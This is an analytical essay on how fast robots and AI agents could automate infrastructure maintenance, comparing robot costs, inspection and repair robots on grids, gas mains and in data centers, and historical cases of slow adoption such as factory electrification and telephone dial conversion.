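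Brooks expects a much smaller fall in price. Computer chips got cheaper because engineers could keep shrinking them, but a robot has to be big and strong enough to move real objects. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him as saying that prices might eventually fall by a factor of four. That would bring the price of Todd's $100,000 robot down to $25,000, not $10,000.

They disagree less about cost than it seems. If a $25,000 robot ran nonstop for three years, as Todd assumes, it would cost about 95 cents an hour, still trivial compared with the cost of a technician. His assumption about durability matters more, because three years of nonstop work is over 26,000 hours, about 21 times as long as the robots worked at BMW. If a $10,000 robot lasted only 1,250 hours, its hardware would cost $8 an hour.

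The world's car factories turn out about 135 billion kilograms of cars a year. Todd estimates that if they could make half that weight in 80-kilogram robots, they would produce over 800 million a year, and he thinks the conversion might take less than five years. Without converting car factories, going from 10,000 to a billion robots a year would take 17 years of annual doubling, or a little over 14 starting from the 50,000 that Counterpoint expects for 2026. A reader of the forum copy of *How quickly could robots scale up?* guessed that production would reach a billion a year within about a year of superintelligence.

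The car-factory estimate is based on weight, but a robot needs motors, gears and sensors that a car plant doesn't make. Todd warns that some component, such as a particular sensor, could become the bottleneck. He also says demand would be lower if robots performed badly, and that today's robots aren't nearly capable enough.

The next table gives the cost of having a robot do an hour of a person's work, for different robot prices and working lives. The other assumptions are the same as in the first table, including half speed and one supervisor for ten robots.

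| Robot price | Lasts 1,000 hours | Lasts 5,000 hours | Lasts 20,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $242 | $64 | $31 |
| $30,000 | $86 | $33 | $23 |
| $10,000 | $42 | $24 | $21 |

If a $30,000 robot lasts more than about 6,150 hours, halving the cost of supervision saves more than halving the robot's price, and doubling its speed saves more than either. If it lasted 20,000 hours, worked at human speed and needed no supervisor, it would cost about $6 an hour.

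The most useful evidence would be a public record of a few dozen robots doing varied maintenance work for at least 5,000 hours each. It would need to list every human intervention, every replaced part and the time each job took, with the same figures for technicians. If robots costing around $30,000 each could do this work for that long at half a person's speed, with one supervisor for every ten robots, price would no longer be a good reason to expect people to keep it. If they kept wearing out before about 2,300 hours, technicians would remain cheaper at today's wages, no matter how many robots were shipped.

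## Why inspection is automated before repair

A robot that only looks at equipment doesn't need the strong, sensitive hands that Brooks says nobody has built. Partly for that reason, inspection robots are already routine on some power grids, while repair robots do a few narrow jobs with a crew nearby. When an inspection robot finds a cracked insulator, someone still has to replace it.

### From a cracked insulator to a working line

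An insulator holds a live wire away from its pole or tower. When one cracks, the work goes roughly like this:

| Step | Who does it now |
|---|---|
| Find the damage | Drones, robots or people on patrol |
| Test the insulator | People, with robots on trial |
| Plan the job and get the part | People using software |
| Drive to the pole and reach the wire | People |
| Cut the power, or shield the crew from it | People |
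| Replace the insulator | People, occasionally a robot |
| Check the work and return the line to service | People |

Chinese grid operators now routinely use drones, robots and AI to look for damage, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). Automated testing is less advanced. When China Daily reported on a robot that tests insulators on high-voltage towers in Jiangsu province, the local utility had only just started trying it on live lines. A technician who climbs a 220-kilovolt tower with double strings of insulators needs more than an hour to test them all, and the robot cuts that time by almost half.

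Robots sometimes do the repair too. In August 2025, a crew in Zhenjiang used one on a damaged insulator on a 10-kilovolt line, and it finished in 20 minutes, according to China Daily's *State Grid Zhenjiang Power Supply Company deploys robot for live-line repair* (2025). The robot can locate the wires and plan its movements, but it didn't get to the pole by itself.

Inspection is easier to automate than repair because the same task repeats more often. A utility with 100,000 poles has to inspect every one on a schedule. If one pole in 200 needs a new insulator each year, the utility makes only 500 of those repairs, across several designs, so it has to spread the cost of preparing a robot over far fewer jobs.

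Mistakes are also less serious in inspection than in repair. A drone that misses a crack may catch it on the next flight, and an engineer can review the pictures months later, but a botched repair can bring down a live wire.

Repair also involves much more contact with the equipment than inspection does. Somebody has to reach the part, isolate it from power or pressure, apply the right amount of force and have the right spare. Sometimes bolts have rusted solid or new parts don't fit, so crews improvise. A qualified person may then have to certify the work.

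Inspection loses much of its advantage over repair, in ease of automation, when the equipment is hard to reach. IEEE ComSoc's *Automating Fiber Testing in the Last Mile* describes a field experiment with a robot that tests fiber connections inside street cabinets. Telecom companies left electronics out of these cabinets to save money, so a person has to go to the cabinet to reach any connection. The United States probably has tens of thousands of these cabinets. Companies with electronics at the same point in their networks can test their lines remotely without a robot.

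### What inspection robots do, and what they cost

State Grid, China's main grid operator, signed a 1 billion yuan deal with the robot maker Deep Robotics in 2023 that covered more than 1,000 substations. By 2025 there were over 600 deployment projects. Li Jiaqi reports these figures in the Jiemian News article *China's power grids gear up for large-scale robot rollout* and puts the number of substations in China at about 100,000, so the deal covered roughly 1 percent of them.

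Li also reports a much larger plan for 2026, citing unnamed people familiar with it. State Grid would buy 8,500 robots and spend 6.8 billion yuan in all, or about $1 billion according to the South China Morning Post's Yang. Dividing each budget by the number of robots gives a rough price per robot for inspection and for repair.

| Type of robot | Number | Budget in yuan | Yuan per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
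| Four-legged, for inspection | 5,000 | 1.5 billion | 300,000 |
| Two-armed, for handling equipment and responding to faults | 3,000 | 1.8 billion | 600,000 |
| Humanoid, for work on live lines | 500 | 2.5 billion | 5,000,000 |

A human inspector costs about 300,000 yuan a year, which is also the price of one four-legged inspection robot. A humanoid robot for live-line work costs almost 17 times as much. At these prices, labor savings alone could justify buying the inspection robots long before they could justify the humanoids, although State Grid might still buy humanoids to keep people away from high voltage.

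The official estimate in the same article, that each robot saves 500,000 to 800,000 yuan a year, is harder to believe. That is more than an inspector costs, so each robot would have to replace more than one person or prevent expensive outages. The plan also aims for robot "penetration" of over 80 percent in key regions by 2027, but it doesn't define the term, so no one can check whether the target is met. A better test of whether the robots work would be how many more State Grid orders after the first batch, since a plan to buy them isn't evidence that they do.

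*How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations* (Data Center Frontier, 2026) describes robots that patrol data center halls, measure conditions such as temperature, and let remote specialists see what is happening. Fortune (2026) reports that Boston Dynamics, which makes the four-legged robot Spot, told Business Insider about a "huge, huge uptick in interest" from data centers. Boston Dynamics sells these robots, however, and its statement doesn't show how many are on patrol.

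Earlier projects are a reason for caution. IBM reportedly used robots to map hot spots in nine data centers, but Data Center Frontier's *Will Robots Usher in the Lights-Out Data Center* found no later account of their use at scale. Meta's inventory-tracking robots have been more successful and now work at several sites. But they can struggle with corners and cables, and their grayscale cameras can't tell a green status light from a red one, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which summarizes reporting by WIRED.

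### Repair robots and the crews around them

Old cast-iron gas mains leak at the joints between lengths of pipe. A robot called CISBOT, made by ULC Technologies, crawls through a main while gas is still flowing and injects sealant into the joints. In 14 years it sealed 50,000 joints, 33,000 of them in the United Kingdom, according to The Construction Index's *Gas pipe robot reaches repairs landmark*. Few repair robots have a record that long, and CISBOT still does essentially one job.

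It also needs people from start to finish. According to slides published by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2017), the New York utility Con Edison digs a hole seven feet long for work on its small mains and installs the fitting through which the robot enters. The contractor operates and maintains the robot. In London, operators drove it from a vehicle parked above the main.

Even so, the London project saved a lot of work. According to Robotics & Innovation's *Cadent deploys robots for London gas main work*, the gas network Cadent treated 1,300 joints from only 20 holes and says the robot shortened the job from three years to seven months. Most of the saving presumably comes from digging up less road. ENR's *Joint Filling Robot Is Game Changer for Gas Utilities* quotes an estimate that robotic sealing costs a quarter as much as sealing by hand and a tenth as much as replacing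 the pipe, although each unit, including its truck, cost about $1 million.

Utilities didn't adopt the robot immediately, despite its large price advantage. According to ENR, Con Edison and National Grid increased their use of the robot in late 2017, after state regulators let them charge customers for the work. A regulated utility's profit from a robot depends partly on which costs it can pass on, so comparing only the costs of the robot and a worker can overstate or understate that profit.

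In January 2026, an operator in Tianshui, in China's Gansu province, used a remotely controlled robot to strip insulation from a live wire and attach a grounding ring, according to China Daily's *Live-line work robot debuts in Tianshui, Gansu* (2026). A grounding ring is a metal fitting where a later crew can connect the line to earth before working on it, so the robot was partly making the line safer for human repair crews.

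That was the Tianshui company's first use of such a robot. Another Gansu utility made its first practical attempt a few months later, in low temperatures at an altitude of about 3,000 meters, according to CRI's *State Grid Gannan Power Supply Company* (2026). These reports come from the utilities or their partners and rarely mention failures. They suggest that live-line robots are spreading to difficult places but are far from routine there.

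West Japan Railway has a more versatile machine, but a person makes all the decisions. It is a two-armed robot mounted on a truck that can drive on rails. The operator sits in a cockpit on the truck, sees through the robot's cameras and controls its arms. The robot reaches 12 meters up, carries up to 40 kilograms, and can hold a paintbrush or a chainsaw, according to *Japan deploys humanoid robot for rail upkeep*. It paints the structures that hold up the overhead wires and cuts back trees, work that exposes people to falls and electric shocks, as the Government of Japan's *Robots Inspired by Disaster* (2026) explains.

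All of these machines work with a crew nearby that can step in when they fail. If the robot on the pole drops a part or the gas robot gets stuck, trained people are a few meters away. This keeps the cost of a failure low, so a robot is worth using well before it is reliable enough to send out alone. Sending it alone would remove the need for a crew on site, but someone would then have to travel there after every failure.

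### Repair in data centers

Some data center faults can be fixed without physical work. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a group of AI agents that handle incidents in a large cloud provider's network. One classifies the incident, one plans a fix, one carries it out by sending commands to the equipment, and one checks the result and reverses the change if it didn't work. The agents resolved more than 90 percent of well-understood failures without a person, in minutes instead of the hours it used to take.

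The system learned its procedures partly from records of what human engineers did. That weakens Lee's argument that essential skills exist only in workers' heads, at least for skills that people exercise by typing. The feel of a connector sliding into place leaves no such record. Malik, who works for Microsoft's cloud business and is evaluating his own system, notes that it covers only some types of incident. People still handle new and unusual failures, and those that cross from the network into other systems.

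When commands don't help, a technician goes to the rack. Many network links end in a transceiver, a plug-in part that converts electrical signals to light. When a link fails at Microsoft, technicians start with the simplest fix and go further only if the fault comes back, according to Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Self-maintaining [networked] systems*.

| What the technician tries | What robots can do |
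|---|---|
| Unplug the transceiver and plug it back in | Microsoft has a prototype, and Meta is testing robots that reseat components |
| Clean the transceiver and the end of the fiber | Microsoft has a prototype that takes a few minutes |
| Replace the transceiver | Microsoft has inserted transceivers in research tests |
| Replace the cable | Meta is testing cable swaps, but Microsoft's project left out laying new fiber |
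| Replace the network card or switch | Neither company's reported trials cover this |

Microsoft's cleaning robot can inspect the ends of eight fibers in under 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained person. If it can't confirm that they are clean, it requests human help. Hong and colleagues found the variety of parts and the dense cabling hardest to deal with. They prefer many small robots to a humanoid, because small ones cost less, are easier to repair, and can work at heights that are awkward for a person.

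Researchers have ranked data-center automation from Level 0, where technicians do everything by hand, to Level 4, where robots do every repair unsupervised. At Level 2, robots do specialized tasks while a person supervises or controls them. The researchers' work in 2024 focused on Levels 1 and 2, and they expected the later levels to be easier to reach from there. That seems optimistic, because going from Level 3 to Level 4 means automating the rarest repairs, where the fixed cost of preparation is hardest to recover. On this scale, the gas robot and the railway machine are at Level 2 at most.

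Microsoft's robots have since removed and replaced every connector on a switch from an Nvidia GB200 system, a type of AI computer, according to the company's *CRAFT*. The team has also built a chopstick-like tool that slides between cables and pushes them aside so that a second arm can reach the port. These research demonstrations don't show how often the robots would damage something in a working data center.

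Meta's trials are closer to ordinary use. It has been testing two robots on cabling at its site in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025. TechRepublic reports that they are slower than technicians and work under supervision. A Meta worker thought a successful version could remove up to 80 percent of the work in some roles. But Meta has acknowledged internally that robots aren't equipped for the intensive cabling in Nvidia's newer GB300 systems, and workers have to move some of its machines between buildings by hand. Helen Oleynikova, who runs a robotics company, told WIRED that the field had produced many pilots and demonstrations, "but no provable working solution".

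Emergencies are harder than single faults because many things break at once. In 2023 a dip in the power supply shut off cooling units at a Microsoft site in Australia. Too few people were in the building to restart them all in time, and an automated system shut down servers to keep them from overheating, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft to create team dedicated to data center automation and robotics*. Cooling units that software could reliably restart would have helped more than a robot that could go to each unit and restart it manually.

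### When better inspection creates more repairs

Catching a fault early can save work, because a planned repair takes less time than an emergency one. But many defects would never have caused a failure, so finding them all leads to repairs that nobody would otherwise have done.

Suppose drones find 100 cracked insulators. Replacing one on a planned visit takes 3 hours of crew time, and dealing with one that has failed takes 12. Replacing them all takes 300 hours. If 40 of them would have failed, the crew has avoided 480 hours of emergency work and comes out ahead. If only 10 would have failed, it has spent 300 hours to avoid 120. In general, early repair saves labor only if the share of defects that would have failed is greater than

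*e*/*f*,

where *e* is the time for an early repair and *f* the time for an emergency one. Here the threshold is 25 percent.

A utility may repair the insulators even if that takes more labor, since an outage or a fire costs far more than crew time. Rules like California's may also require the repairs. The first years of drone inspection could therefore bring a surge of repairs as crews fix old defects that nobody had noticed.

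There is little measured evidence. *How to Integrate Digital Twin and Virtual Reality in Robotics Systems* (2023) repeats an estimate that regular preventive maintenance can avoid 30 to 40 percent of the system timeouts that hardware failures cause in data centers. Even if the estimate is right, it measures timeouts avoided rather than hours of work saved, and preventive maintenance also takes hours of work.

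Extra visits can also cause new faults. Hong and colleagues report that technicians who move cables to reach one part can disturb nearby connections. This is one reason operators service very little data-center hardware before it fails. If one visit in ten created a fault that needed another visit, 100 faults would take about 111 visits. A robot that disturbed nearby connections less would reduce that number and make early maintenance more attractive.

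A machine can change the threshold, as the gas robot does. Digging down to a joint that isn't leaking yet would rarely be worthwhile. But once the robot is inside a large main, it can seal over 110 joints from one entry point, including sound ones, according to Utility Dive's *ULC Technologies Expands CISBOT Robotic Gas Main Repair Technology* (2024), a press release from the maker. Early repair then costs so little that it is worthwhile even if few of the joints would have leaked.

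A utility could measure the effect on labor by introducing drones in some districts a few years before others and comparing total repair hours, including emergencies. The comparison would have to continue past the initial backlog, because data from the first year alone would probably make drones seem to add work.

### Designing the repair away

A firm can build equipment that doesn't need a repair instead of building a robot to do it. In 2018 Microsoft sank a sealed container with 864 servers off Scotland's Orkney Islands, where no technician could reach them. It raised the container two years later and reported that the servers had failed at one-eighth the rate of similar ones on land. The company has since ended the project.

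An operator that doesn't repair servers has to install spares from the start. If 3 percent of servers fail each year, about 14 percent will have failed after five years, so the operator has to install 16 percent more servers than it needs. At one-eighth of that failure rate, 2 percent more is enough. Leaving a sealed module unrepaired can therefore be cheap, provided that sealing does prevent most failures.

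Sealed modules are a bad fit for AI computers because the hardware is so expensive. A loose cable inside one can put a whole server out of use, even though a technician with access could fix it in minutes. Hong and colleagues add that a single failed link can take a significant part of a cluster of AI chips offline, and that a spare for every link would cost too much and use too much energy. Operators will pay more for repairs, by people or machines, when the hardware is more valuable.

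Current designs make only some repairs unnecessary. Nvidia now builds the optical parts of some network switches into the switch itself, which eliminates the plug-in transceivers that Microsoft's robots reseat and clean. Supermicro, which sells the equipment, claims in *Building More Efficient, Reliable AI Infrastructure with NVIDIA's Photonics Switches* that AI systems run five times longer without interruption as a result. If a built-in part fails, the operator may have to replace a larger component than a transceiver.

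Other designs still require repairs but make them easier for a machine to do. SoftBank has developed a server rack that draws power from metal bars at the back and has cooling connectors that join when a unit slides into place, so nobody has to see or handle them. The company planned to test the rack with robots and use it at a data center in Hokkaido due to open by March 2027, according to Robotics & Automation News (2025). At an internet exchange in Frankfurt, the operator DE-CIX mounted a robotic arm on the frame that holds the network connections, and the arm plugs and unplugs them. Because the arm is fixed in place and handles only one kind of plug, it avoids most of the difficulties that Meta's robots have with cabling.

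*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) proposes the most extreme version so far, which exists only as a design. Robots in these space-based data centers would repair each other with standard replacement joints, cameras and controllers. Fixed arms would repair the mobile robots, mobile robots would bring parts to the arms, and there would be at least one complete spare robot or its equivalent in parts. A visiting spacecraft could replace the whole set, and people would intervene only if all of that failed.

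The design treats robots as spare capacity. If each of four robots is available 95 percent of the time and any two are enough for critical repairs, the chance that at least two are available is

1 − 0.05⁴ − 4 × 0.95 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.9995.

That leaves about four hours a year without enough robots. The calculation assumes that robots fail independently, but the design study warns that shared software, rails or power could disable several at once. If a shared fault stopped all four robots 1 percent of the time, the shortfall would grow to about 92 hours a year. Adding a fifth robot with the same software would hardly help.

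Replacing whole units also moves work elsewhere. Instead of a technician opening a server on site, another technician may refurbish it in a workshop, or factory workers may build a new one. This is progress toward automation, because machines are easier to use in a workshop than in thousands of scattered buildings. But it reduces dependence on people only if the workshop and the factory also need fewer of them.

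### Counting the visits

The best single measure of progress would be the share of repair orders a company closes without sending a person to the site, tracked over several years. Malik's figure of more than 90 percent comes closest, but it covers only familiar network problems. If those made up 60 percent of all incidents and the agents resolved none of the others, the overall share would be about 54 percent. That figure would still exclude power, cooling and hardware failures.

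The share of repairs closed remotely can also rise without any fall in human work. Suppose a utility has 1,000 repair orders a year, closes 100 remotely and sends crews to the other 900. Better sensors then find 4,000 more small faults that software can correct. The remote share rises from 10 to 82 percent, but crews still make 900 visits. A company should therefore also publish the number of crew visits per 1,000 kilometers of line or per 1,000 servers.

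If a person drives the robot to the site or stands by to rescue it, that has to count as a visit. The London gas project would then score zero, even though it finished the work in about a fifth of the time. That score would correctly measure dependence, because none of the joints would have been sealed without the crew. Repairs that fail again within a few months should count against the machine. The company should report remote control separately, since a repair with nobody on site can still need a person at a screen.

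The reasons for the remaining crew visits matter as much as their number. If crews went out a tenth as often as they do today, but only for faults that black out a region, the grid would still depend on them almost as heavily. If visits fell that far over ten years for both major and minor faults, including after storms, repair would be becoming automated as inspection did. If the number of visits stayed flat over the same period while robots became cheaper and inspection kept improving, that would be strong evidence that people still did the hard part of maintenance.

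## How fast old plant can be replaced or refitted

The number of crew visits could also stay flat because the equipment is old. Robots might be able to repair equipment designed for them while most equipment in use still needs human repair crews. On this view, even if robots cost less than crews, people will still spend decades maintaining infrastructure, because working power grids are replaced slowly.

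Lee estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a perfect humanoid robot to mass use. That includes the time needed to produce cheap, repairable robots, but doesn't account for the age of the buildings they would work in. In his debate with Cotra, he compares this to self-driving taxis. Waymo basically has the technology now, he says, but it still needs years to build up its fleet and get regulatory approval before most taxis are driverless.

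In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy, according to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*. In a set of slides, Narayanan separates the invention of a method, the development of products that use it, and the spread of those products, which happens "at human speed". According to the slides, about 40 percent of American adults use generative AI, but it is used in only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. He argues that slow adoption also slows invention, because AI now has to learn by doing, which it can do only where people use it.

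Users don't have to build anything new to use generative AI, so those figures can't show how much old plant slows the adoption of machines. Narayanan's historical comparison to the electrification of factories is more useful for that.

### How long old equipment stays

Capital turnover is the rate at which buildings and equipment wear out or owners replace them. If every asset lasts *T* years and owners replace an equal share each year, the share of today's assets still in use after *t* years is

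1 − *t*/*T*.

If assets last 40 years, owners replace 2.5 percent of them a year. Half of today's assets are still in use after 20 years, and owners replace the last of them in year 40.

Most infrastructure also grows. If the total stock grows at a rate *g*, today's assets make up a share

(1 − *t*/*T*) / (1 + *g*)^*t*

of everything in use after *t* years.

| Growth per year | Today's assets as a share of the total after 10 years | After 20 years |
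|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 50% |
| 3% | 56% | 28% |
| 10% | 29% | 7% |

Growth makes the old assets a smaller part of the total without removing any of them. In every row, half of today's assets are still running after 20 years, and they still break. That matters little if the new plant can run without the old, as a data center with its own power plant might. But a data center that gets its electricity through a 50-year-old substation needs somebody to maintain it.

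### When scrapping early pays

Owners can speed up turnover by scrapping equipment that still works. As with a robot that a firm already owns, only future costs count. Scrapping pays if

*R*ₒₗ𝒹 − *R*ₙₑ𝓌 > *K*,

where the two *R*s are the yearly running costs of the old plant and the new one, and *K* is the yearly cost of buying the new plant, including interest.

Suppose a water company spends $400,000 a year on labor to maintain a pumping station. A new station laid out for robots would save $300,000 of that. The new station would last 40 years and cost $10 million. Paying off a 40-year loan at 7 percent would take about $750,000 a year, so the company keeps the old station and its crew.

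Once the old station wears out, the company has to buy a new one anyway. If a layout designed for robots adds $1 million to the price, it costs an extra $75,000 a year and saves $300,000 a year. The company then easily chooses that layout, even though neither the robots nor the wages have changed.

The company could also refit the old station. If the refit costs $2 million and the station has ten years left, that comes to about $285,000 a year, just under the saving. With only four years left, it comes to $590,000 a year, and the company would rather wait. A station near the end of its life may therefore keep its crew while a newer one nearby gets robots.

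Rapid automation would change these sums, and could favor either replacing the old station or keeping it. If the labor saving were two and a half times as large because the last maintenance workers had become so expensive, scrapping the old station would break even. If robots could build the new one for half the price, an annual saving of $375,000 would be enough to justify replacement. But a rush to invest could also push up interest rates. At 15 percent, interest on the $10 million station would be $1.5 million a year, and the company would keep the old one for longer.

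### Transformers that outlive their design

Transformers change the voltage of electricity on its way from the power plant to the customer. NREL, a US government energy laboratory, estimates that the country has 60 to 80 million distribution transformers, the smaller kind found on poles and beside buildings. It modeled their ages because the United States has no public register of them, and estimates that about 55 percent are more than 33 years old, or about 50 percent on its conservative estimate.

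If transformers lasted 40 years and utilities replaced them evenly, only 17.5 percent would be over 33 years old. If 50 to 55 percent were over that age, the same method would give a life of 66 to 73 years. Utilities probably installed transformers in waves, so this doesn't measure how long they last, but it is consistent with what NREL researchers have seen. Reliamag's *The Aging Transformer Fleet* reports their observation that units designed to last 30 to 40 years routinely reach 40 or 50, and some pass 60.

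The better-known claim that the average American transformer is about 40 years old has much weaker support. Reliamag traced it to a Department of Energy report on large power transformers, which serve the high-voltage network and number perhaps in the tens of thousands. The department relied on industry witnesses' estimates from a 2011 trade hearing, and nobody seems to have published a newer count. The department also found units still working after more than 70 years.

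A 40-year life is therefore a cautious assumption for the grid. If transformers lasted 70 years, 71 percent of today's would still be in use after 20 years.

An old fleet could also speed up the change, because a utility that has to replace a transformer anyway can choose one that suits robots. Factory output would then limit the pace. Replacing half the fleet within ten years would mean replacing 5 percent a year, more than three times the rate needed if transformers last 66 years. NIAC's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a draft report from a council that advises the US president on infrastructure, put the wait for a transformer at two to four years, up from months in 2020. One American factory quoted five years.

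The shortage of small transformers has since eased. By mid-2025, delivery took about 30 weeks for distribution transformers and 128 weeks for large power transformers, according to figures collected by Reliamag. Prices rose by roughly 40 percent after inflation between 2020 and 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Distribution Transformers*. High prices and long waits give utilities good reason to keep repairing the equipment they own.

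Old equipment slows automation only where it needs a different design. If a robot could repair an old transformer as it stands, automation could proceed before the transformer was replaced. Where a new design was needed in factories, owners took about 30 years to find out how different it had to be.

### Factories that changed only the engine

Before electricity, a factory had one steam engine or water wheel, which turned long iron or steel shafts under the ceiling of each floor. Leather belts ran from the shafts to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and if the engine failed the whole factory could stop.

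Electric motors first drove factory machinery in about 1883. According to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), owners usually replaced the steam engine and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, motors went into the basement near the old engines and turned the same shafts. One motor ran 1,200 looms. The refit was quick because only the power source changed.

It also kept most of the old system's faults. From the late 1890s, owners began to give each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. Later each machine got its own motor, which eliminated the shafts. Factories could then be lighter, single-story buildings, with the machines arranged in the order the work passed through them.

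In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machines, and their share took roughly two more decades to reach half, according to *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990). The share was almost 80 percent by 1929, according to *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999). David and Wright argue that the start was slow largely because it didn't pay to replace plants that still worked, an example of the scrapping rule.

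Old plant was only one of the causes. David and Wright also report that electricity from regional utilities became much cheaper from 1914 to 1917, and that after mass immigration from Europe ended, industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher relative to prices than a decade earlier. Owners in the 1920s faced both changes and also had money to invest.

Electricity's share of the power driving machinery in American factories rose in the 1920s more because capacity grew than because owners scrapped old equipment. By Devine's figures, total capacity rose from 29.4 million horsepower in 1919 to 43.2 million in 1929. If owners had kept every steam engine and water wheel and made all the additions electric, the electric share would have risen from 50 percent to about 66. It reached 78 percent, so capacity of the older kinds must have fallen by about a third in ten years. Some older plants still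 turned their shafts with electric motors in the 1960s.

Accounts of electrification usually focus on productivity, which rose sharply only after factories were redesigned. A utility that sends robots into an unaltered substation may gain as little productivity as the Taftville mill did from its basement motors, but the substation could still end up running without a crew.

### Why telephone operators lasted until 1978

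In early telephone exchanges, an operator connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1889, Almon Strowger invented a machine that could do this. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, opened its first dial exchange in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919 and replaced its last manual one, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in 1978.

Feigenbaum and Gross (2023), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, investigated why AT&T took nearly a century to automate one task, despite having so much money, knowledge and equipment of its own. Part of the delay in the first 30 years had nothing to do with old plant, because the machines weren't good enough. In AT&T's trials in the early 1900s, they saved little money and didn't improve service, and they didn't match telephone operators for speed and accuracy until the late 1910s.

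Replacing operators was also slow because they did far more than plug in wires. They timed calls, wrote billing tickets, looked up numbers, handled emergencies and helped callers when calls failed. Callers in big cities asked for an exchange by name, so AT&T added letters to the dial to let them enter the name themselves. It also had to issue new telephones and directories, teach customers to dial, and get regulators to approve new prices.

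Feigenbaum and Gross call this an integral task, meaning one that is part of many of a firm's other activities. In their model, each activity consists of its own task and the integral one, and the activity costs less if people do both or machines do both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an activity costs $1.00 before any savings. A machine saves 10 cents on each of the two tasks, and doing both tasks the same way saves 15 cents.

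| Who does the work | Cost per activity |
|---|---|
| People do both tasks | $0.85 |
| A machine does only the integral task | $0.90 |
| Machines do both tasks | $0.65 |

Automating only the integral task raises the cost, even if the machine is free. The firm can lower the cost by automating every activity, but then it has to buy all the machines at once. As in the O-ring model, a firm that tests one machine at a time may find that none of them is profitable.

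Once AT&T knew how to convert a telephone exchange to dial service, each conversion took two to three years of installing equipment and preparing customers. In most smaller cities, everyone then switched over at once. Converting the whole country still took 59 years. Dial service covered 32 percent of AT&T's system by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940, and the rest took another 38 years. The Depression and the Second World War slowed the work, but the size of the town affected the timing more.

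| Cities by population in 1910 | Share with at least some dial service by 1940 |
|---|---|
| Largest 50 | 98% |
| 51st to 100th | 79% |
| 101st to 500th | 31% |
| All smaller ones in the sample | 7% |

With *Q* subscribers there are *Q*(*Q* − 1)/2 possible connections. A town of 2,000 subscribers has about 2 million, and a city of 200,000 has about 20 billion, so a hundred times as many subscribers means 10,000 times as many connections. Feigenbaum and Gross argue that the cost of manual service grew roughly this way, which made the savings from automation very large in big cities and small everywhere else.

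Repair work probably grows only in proportion to a utility's size, so a utility with a hundred times as many poles has about a hundred times as many broken insulators. Small utilities would still have trouble recovering the fixed cost of preparing robots, but they should be at less of a disadvantage than a small telephone exchange, and the last of them might not take 59 years to automate.

A few independent telephone companies installed automatic switches before AT&T did, in rural exchanges where it was hard to staff a switchboard all night for a handful of calls. Remote power equipment poses a similar problem, since a crew has to be available at all hours for very little work.

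Britain and Australia were no faster. Both opened their first automatic exchange in 1912, and the last manual one closed in 1976 in Britain and in 1991 in Australia. State-owned postal services ran the telephones there, so AT&T's private ownership can't explain the delay. But none of the three operators faced much competition. Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that competition would have helped, because it would have split the market and left each company with fewer calls to spread the cost over. The case fits electricity grids, which regulated monopolies also tend to run, better than data centers.

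A new technology can spread much faster when it needs no other changes. Feigenbaum and Gross give the example of hybrid seed corn, which farmers could plant without changing much else. Ports were more like the telephone exchange, because cranes could replace most of the men who loaded ships by hand only after companies had also invested heavily in standard containers, new ships and rebuilt docks.

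### Robots for buildings made for people

A humanoid robot is meant to work in existing plant. If it can climb the same ladder, open the same cabinet and turn the same bolt as a technician, the owner can automate the work without waiting for the plant to wear out. The delay then depends on how soon factories can make enough robots, and humanoid output is already growing quickly from a low base.

An imperfect robot can be good enough if the owner makes small changes to the plant. Lee's suggestion of bigger knobs for robots with poor hands is one cheap refit. Putting new handles and connectors on the pumping station's existing valves would cost $200,000, or about $28,500 a year over ten years, a tenth of the cost of the full refit. Many old plants might need no more than that, though some would have parts that a robot couldn't reach without major work.

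AT&T discovered many of the changes needed to automate its telephone exchanges only gradually, by running trials and watching other companies. Data-center owners could still face the same problem. A technician who replaces fans also signs for deliveries, lets contractors in, and notices when something smells of burning. If a robot replaces the fans, somebody else has to do the other tasks, and the owner may not have a full list of them.

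It did eventually have a standard procedure it could reuse at each exchange. AI systems could probably develop such procedures faster and share them with every site at once. This would be easier in data centers, where one company may own many similar buildings, than on a grid that dozens of utilities built over a century.

The awkward stage of automation may be when people and robots share a building. While technicians work there, the owner has to light the aisles, keep the air breathable and keep the robots a safe distance from people. The owner can stop doing all of this once the last technician leaves. The middle row of the cost table shows the same problem, so a site might stay half automated for a long time or skip that stage entirely.

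### How new AI's own infrastructure is

The infrastructure that AI systems use most directly is much younger than the grid. In a stock that grows by a rate *g* every year, the share built in the last *n* years is at least

1 − 1/(1 + *g*)^*n*.

The true share is higher if owners also replace old sites.

| Growth in data-center capacity per year | Share less than four years old |
|---|---|
| 20% | 52% |
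| 50% | 80% |
| 100% | 94% |

If AI data-center capacity has been growing by half every year, four-fifths of it is less than four years old, and at that rate today's sites will be a fifth of the total in four years. If the chips last five to seven years, an operator can also choose new racks, cables and connectors several times during the life of one building.

New data centers aren't necessarily suitable for robots, though. Meta's robots can't handle the cabling in some of Nvidia's newest systems. Companies are building data centers before they know what a good repair robot will need. If such robots arrive in ten years, owners will have to refit the data centers of 2026 along with their older plant.

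A data center's grid connection is often older than the building. A new data center may get its own substation, but the power still travels over a regional network where, if NREL is right, about half of the small transformers date from before the mid-1990s. If machines maintain 90 percent of data-center capacity, but half of that capacity gets its power through substations that need human crews, then at least half of the capacity still depends on people. Suppliers of chips, chemicals and metals also use many plants and mines older than the AI industry.

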